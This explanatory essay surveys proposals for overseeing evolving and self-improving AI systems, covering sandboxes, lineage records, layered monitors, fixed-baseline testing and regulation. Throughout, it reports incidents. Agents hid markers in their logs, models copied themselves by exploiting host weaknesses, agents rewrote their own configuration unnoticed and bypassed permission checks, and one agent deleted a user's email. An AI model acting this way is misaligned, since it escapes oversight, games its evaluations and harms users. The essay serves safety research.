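Sandboxes are in regular use, but they address only one kind of failure. Blocking the network would have stopped the GenProg variants that emailed their developers, but stopping the variants that slept forever requires a limit on elapsed time. Sandboxes also do not prevent specification gaming. The agent that removed the markers from its logs did so by editing code it was allowed to edit.

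A sandbox is also software and may have faults. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which language models copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in the host computer. A sandbox that contained Tierra's 80-instruction programs may therefore fail to contain a capable coding agent. Even a secure sandbox gives no protection once someone takes the winning design out and uses it.

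### Control over copying

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want to control copying everywhere, not just within one experiment. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, their most important recommendation is that the reproduction of AI systems stay under "absolute and complete" central human control. They want complete control because partial control favours whichever variants can escape it.

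Absolute control over copying would be easy in a laboratory search, because an outer program already makes all the copies. It would be much harder for models whose weights anyone can download, because there is no central place where people copy them and a government can't recall existing copies. Control would therefore have to begin with limits on releasing weights, which would mostly burden researchers and companies that have nothing to do with evolutionary search. The proposal is untested, and a standard of perfection is little help in deciding which imperfect controls are worth having.

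The abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI* also recommends treating model variants as genetic material and changing selection to work against deception and loss of control. Rana and Singh apply the idea of genetic material to fine-tuned models, merges of several models, and adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that alter a model's behaviour. An adapter can carry a trait from one version to the next, so it needs a record of where it came from, even though it may be a tiny file compared with the model.

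Changing what selection rewards would address the cause of the problem instead of containing the result. But a search can penalise only the deception that its tests detect, and Ofria's digital organisms show that undetected deception can survive selection. Müller and colleagues also expect more useful AI systems to be harder to control. If they are right, users who choose the most useful version will also be selecting systems that are harder to control.

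### When a system could become a lineage

Most AI assessments measure how capable a model is. Rana and Singh would also ask whether the system can "become a lineage", and their five properties are meant to help answer that. The same question could be asked of a coding agent that rewrites its own software in a closed test environment, much as the Darwin Gödel Machine did.

| Property | In the closed test | What would change the answer |
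|---|---|---|
| Copies itself without people | No; a separate program makes the copies | Permission to start new copies |
| Changes persist | Yes; an archive keeps the altered code | Deleting the changes after each task |
| Produces variation | Yes; the agent rewrites its tools and instructions | Making its code read-only |
| Something selects among variants | Yes; a benchmark and a fixed rule | Selection by users or by income would replace the experimenters' choice |
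| Reaches outside resources | No | A browser, a cloud account or control of a robot |

An agent that can't copy itself or reach outside resources can't spread on its own, so the main danger is that somebody deploys a bad version. If its owner gives it a cloud account and permission to start copies of itself, a test of the model's abilities would miss the change.

An assessor would also have to find out who can alter each answer. Zhang and colleagues suggested that future versions of their system might change how the system keeps its archive and chooses parents. An agent that could rewrite those rules would influence which of its descendants survived, even inside a sandbox.

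Rana and Singh tie the assessment to conditions for release. Agents must run in a sandbox and must not obtain cloud computers by themselves or deploy themselves without supervision. An independent system must log their riskiest actions. The agents must also pass shutdown tests that the developer set in advance, including some under conditions unlike those in training. Setting the tests in advance stops a developer from choosing easy ones after seeing how the agent behaves.

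Another condition is that every variant be signed and revocable. A digital signature lets a computer check that an approved organisation released exactly this file. If an agent changes its own code, the signature no longer matches, and a computer that checks signatures will refuse to run the new version until somebody approves it. On such computers, an agent can't drift gradually without somebody approving each change. Signing would also slow down agents meant to improve while in use, and it has no effect on computers that don't check signatures.

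Rana and Singh call these conditions thresholds, but most of them are yes-or-no rules. Their letter doesn't say how much persistence or variation is too much, and it presents no data. Sandboxes, signatures and independent logs are ordinary security practice. Nobody has shown that an assessor could use the five properties to predict which systems will become hard to control.

They also want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records covering prompts, memories, tools, adapters, merges, reward models and deployment settings. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive, a simpler version of such a record, let its developers trace the false perfect score to a particular edit. *Position* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026) cites a report from outside the laboratory about OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own computers. One OpenClaw agent scheduled a nightly job that added new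 instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed for two weeks that its behaviour had drifted. A lineage record would have contained the first edit by the next morning, but somebody would still have had to read it. For most searches, reviewing the records would be a greater burden than storing them.

### Oversight that changes with the system

Sheth and colleagues had argued in 2025 that open-ended systems need their own safety research. Their 2026 paper makes the case that a developer can't certify such a system once and then leave it running. They define the risk of a future product a, as judged at time t, as

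R_t(a) = E[h(a) | M_t],

where h(a) is the harm it would do and M_t is what the observer has learned by time t. Certification fails if one product has a risk below the accepted limit and a later product has a risk above it.

This shows that such a failure is possible, not that it is likely. The products of an open-ended system keep getting harder to predict, but an unpredictable product can be harmless. Sheth and colleagues similarly note that novelty and learnability alone don't imply that alignment will fail. The practical conclusion still holds, because a test of today's products is weak evidence about products unlike them.

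One proposal is to arrange oversight in layers, so that a monitor that uses little compute checks every design and sends suspicious ones to a stronger model or a person. Suppose a search makes 100,000 designs a day, the monitor sends 1 percent of them to a stronger model, and that model sends a tenth of those to people. People then have to examine only 100 designs a day. But if the monitor misses one in ten unsafe designs, people never see the ones it missed, and the search can build on them. Giving people a random sample of the designs the monitor did not flag would at least let them estimate how many unsafe ones it misses.

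Another proposal is an overseer that evolves alongside the system it judges. This might keep up with new behaviour better than a fixed test, but it could cycle or stall, as coevolution often does. Keeping every earlier failure as a permanent test should help, as the growing list of old champions reduced cycling in Core War.

Sheth and colleagues also propose limits on the search. It could be confined to a certain distance from what is known to be safe, or kept from making designs too complicated for people to understand. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *What If AI Never Stops Learning?* (2026), a summary from a co-author's institute, acknowledges that tight constraints may limit the creativity that makes open-ended AI valuable. A limit on distance may also fail to exclude dangerous designs. In Tierra, flipping a single bit was enough to turn a self-sufficient program into a parasite.

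Sheth and colleagues present these ideas as directions for research and don't test them. They acknowledge the objections that present systems are too weak to need such precautions and that open-ended systems can't be controlled anyway. Another OpenClaw incident partly counters the first objection. An agent lost its instruction to ask before acting when its software condensed a long history to save space. It then began deleting its user's email, and the user couldn't stop it remotely. The agent was doing an ordinary task, so the incident provides little evidence about open-ended search, but it shows that a weak system can do damage and that a safety rule shouldn't be stored only in memory that the system can lose.

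### Testing successive versions

If the tests change along with the system, a better score may only mean that the tests became easier. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, propose keeping one set of tests fixed for comparison. The change in risk from one version to the next is then

Δr = r(S_{t+1}; J\*, E\*) − r(S_t; J\*, E\*),

where S_t is the system after t updates, J\* is a fixed evaluator and E\* is a fixed test environment. For example, if version 7 bypasses a permission check in 2 of 200 tests and version 8 does so in 6 of 200, the measured risk has risen by two percentage points. A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

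One reason to follow a system over many updates is that small increases in risk can add up unnoticed. If each update raised the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, no single comparison would detect the change, but after a hundred updates the risk would have risen by ten points. Gong and colleagues propose recording the highest risk reached, the time until the first failure and the time needed to recover. They would also count failures per opportunity, because an agent that acts more often will have more failures even if it is no more likely to fail each time.

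A fault can also persist after its source is removed. In the main example from Gong and colleagues, two coding agents find a way around a permission check. One agent keeps no record of it. The other stores the trick as a reusable skill, earns a high score with it and uses it again, and developers then train a new model on the results. Deleting the skill wouldn't change the new model. Gong and colleagues propose the following test to measure how much of a fault remains.

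1. Save a version of the system as a baseline.
2. Introduce a controlled fault, such as a false record that a user gave permission for something, and let the system keep updating itself.
3. Remove the false record, but keep everything that the system has built since.
4. Test for unsafe behaviour, while making sure that the system doesn't encounter the false record again.
5. Repair the system, let it resume updating, and check whether the fault returns and whether useful skills have survived.

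Tests of later versions can't by themselves show that the updates caused a change, since the tasks or the surroundings may have changed too. Gong and colleagues would therefore run two copies from the same starting point and stop one of them from updating some part, such as its memory. The effect of the updates after h rounds is

Γ = E[g(evolving copy) − g(frozen copy)],

where g is a safety measurement and E is the average over repeated runs. If both copies become equally unsafe, something other than those updates is responsible. The comparison is expensive because a search can take a different course each time. At the Darwin Gödel Machine's two weeks per run, ten runs in sequence would take about 20 weeks, before any frozen copies.

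A separate calculation shows whether selection is increasing the risk. Suppose an agent proposes two updates, one of which would make it act harmfully 10 percent of the time and the other 30 percent. The average is 20 percent, so if the system always accepts the more harmful update, selection has raised the risk by ten percentage points. Gong and colleagues can do this calculation only if the system keeps the updates it rejected, which many searches discard. Rejected updates are worth storing because the remedy depends on where the risk comes from. If most of the proposals are dangerous, the developer has to change how the system generates them, but if the system keeps picking the dangerous ones, the fault is in the score it uses to choose.

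Fixed tests eventually become outdated because they don't cover new kinds of failure. Developers can add tests and still compare versions if they run the old and new tests on the same saved version. Suppose an unchanged version has a measured risk of 4 percent under the old tests and 7 percent under the new ones. The three-point increase comes from the change in tests, so a later version that also scores 7 percent under the new tests may be no less safe.

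Gong and colleagues describe this programme but do not carry it out. In their permission study, Zhang, Wang and colleagues did something close to parts of it, but only on small artificial tasks. Nobody has applied the whole method to a system that changes its model, memory, tools and evaluator together.

### Separating proposals from approval

Tests make a difference only if they affect which version runs. Gong and colleagues would let a system propose changes but not approve them. A coding agent could suggest a new skill, but it couldn't edit the security tests or give itself more permissions. Each new version would run separately from the active one until it passed, and the final decision would belong to someone whose authority the update couldn't change. These limits address the risk that an agent improves its score by weakening the tests. They also delay updates and rule out any real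 improvements that would require changing the protected parts.

Using a separate evaluator doesn't guarantee an independent judgement, because two language models that learned from similar data may overlook the same fault. Updates that are safe separately can also be unsafe together. One update might let an agent save files from strangers in a shared folder, while another lets it run any program in that folder. Each could pass its own tests, but together they would let strangers run programs on the agent's computer. Developers can't test every combination, since 20 components, each with an old and a new version, can be combined in about a million ways (2^20). Gong and colleagues list this as an open problem.

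If a fault gets through testing, developers can use the lineage record to find later versions that might have inherited it, then isolate and retest them. The same fault in two related versions doesn't prove inheritance, because both may have learned it from the same outside source. Restoring an older version may not undo the damage. For example, if a bad controller has started a series of failures in an electricity grid, reinstalling the old controller won't bring the power back.

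### What laws and policies require

Rana and Singh say that current approaches, including the European Union's AI Act and the risk management framework of NIST, the US standards institute, focus on matters such as intended use, capability, human oversight and monitoring after release. They consider these approaches necessary, but say that the approaches don't by themselves identify when a system becomes a population of agents that persist, change and undergo selection.

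Some existing rules overlap with the proposals. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically and to let a person interrupt them, and includes provisions for systems that continue to learn after they go on the market. But it exempts military systems and systems built solely for scientific research, so many experiments with evolutionary search would be exempt. The NIST framework is voluntary. The Pentagon's directive requires a new review when a weapon system has changed substantially.

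Companies' own policies also partly overlap with Rana and Singh's assessment. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework set thresholds for a model's ability to speed up AI research, but listed autonomous replication and adaptation only as a subject for further study. Both concern what a model can do, whereas their assessment also covers what the model's owner has connected it to.

Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) includes a companion report with ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents in general. The principles include least privilege (giving an agent only the access it needs), traceable identity, auditability and interruptibility. They would support several of the measures proposed for evolving systems, but they aren't binding until a government or company adopts them. A regulator could extend the logging duty in the AI Act so that the record of each action also identified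 the version that took it and that version's ancestors.
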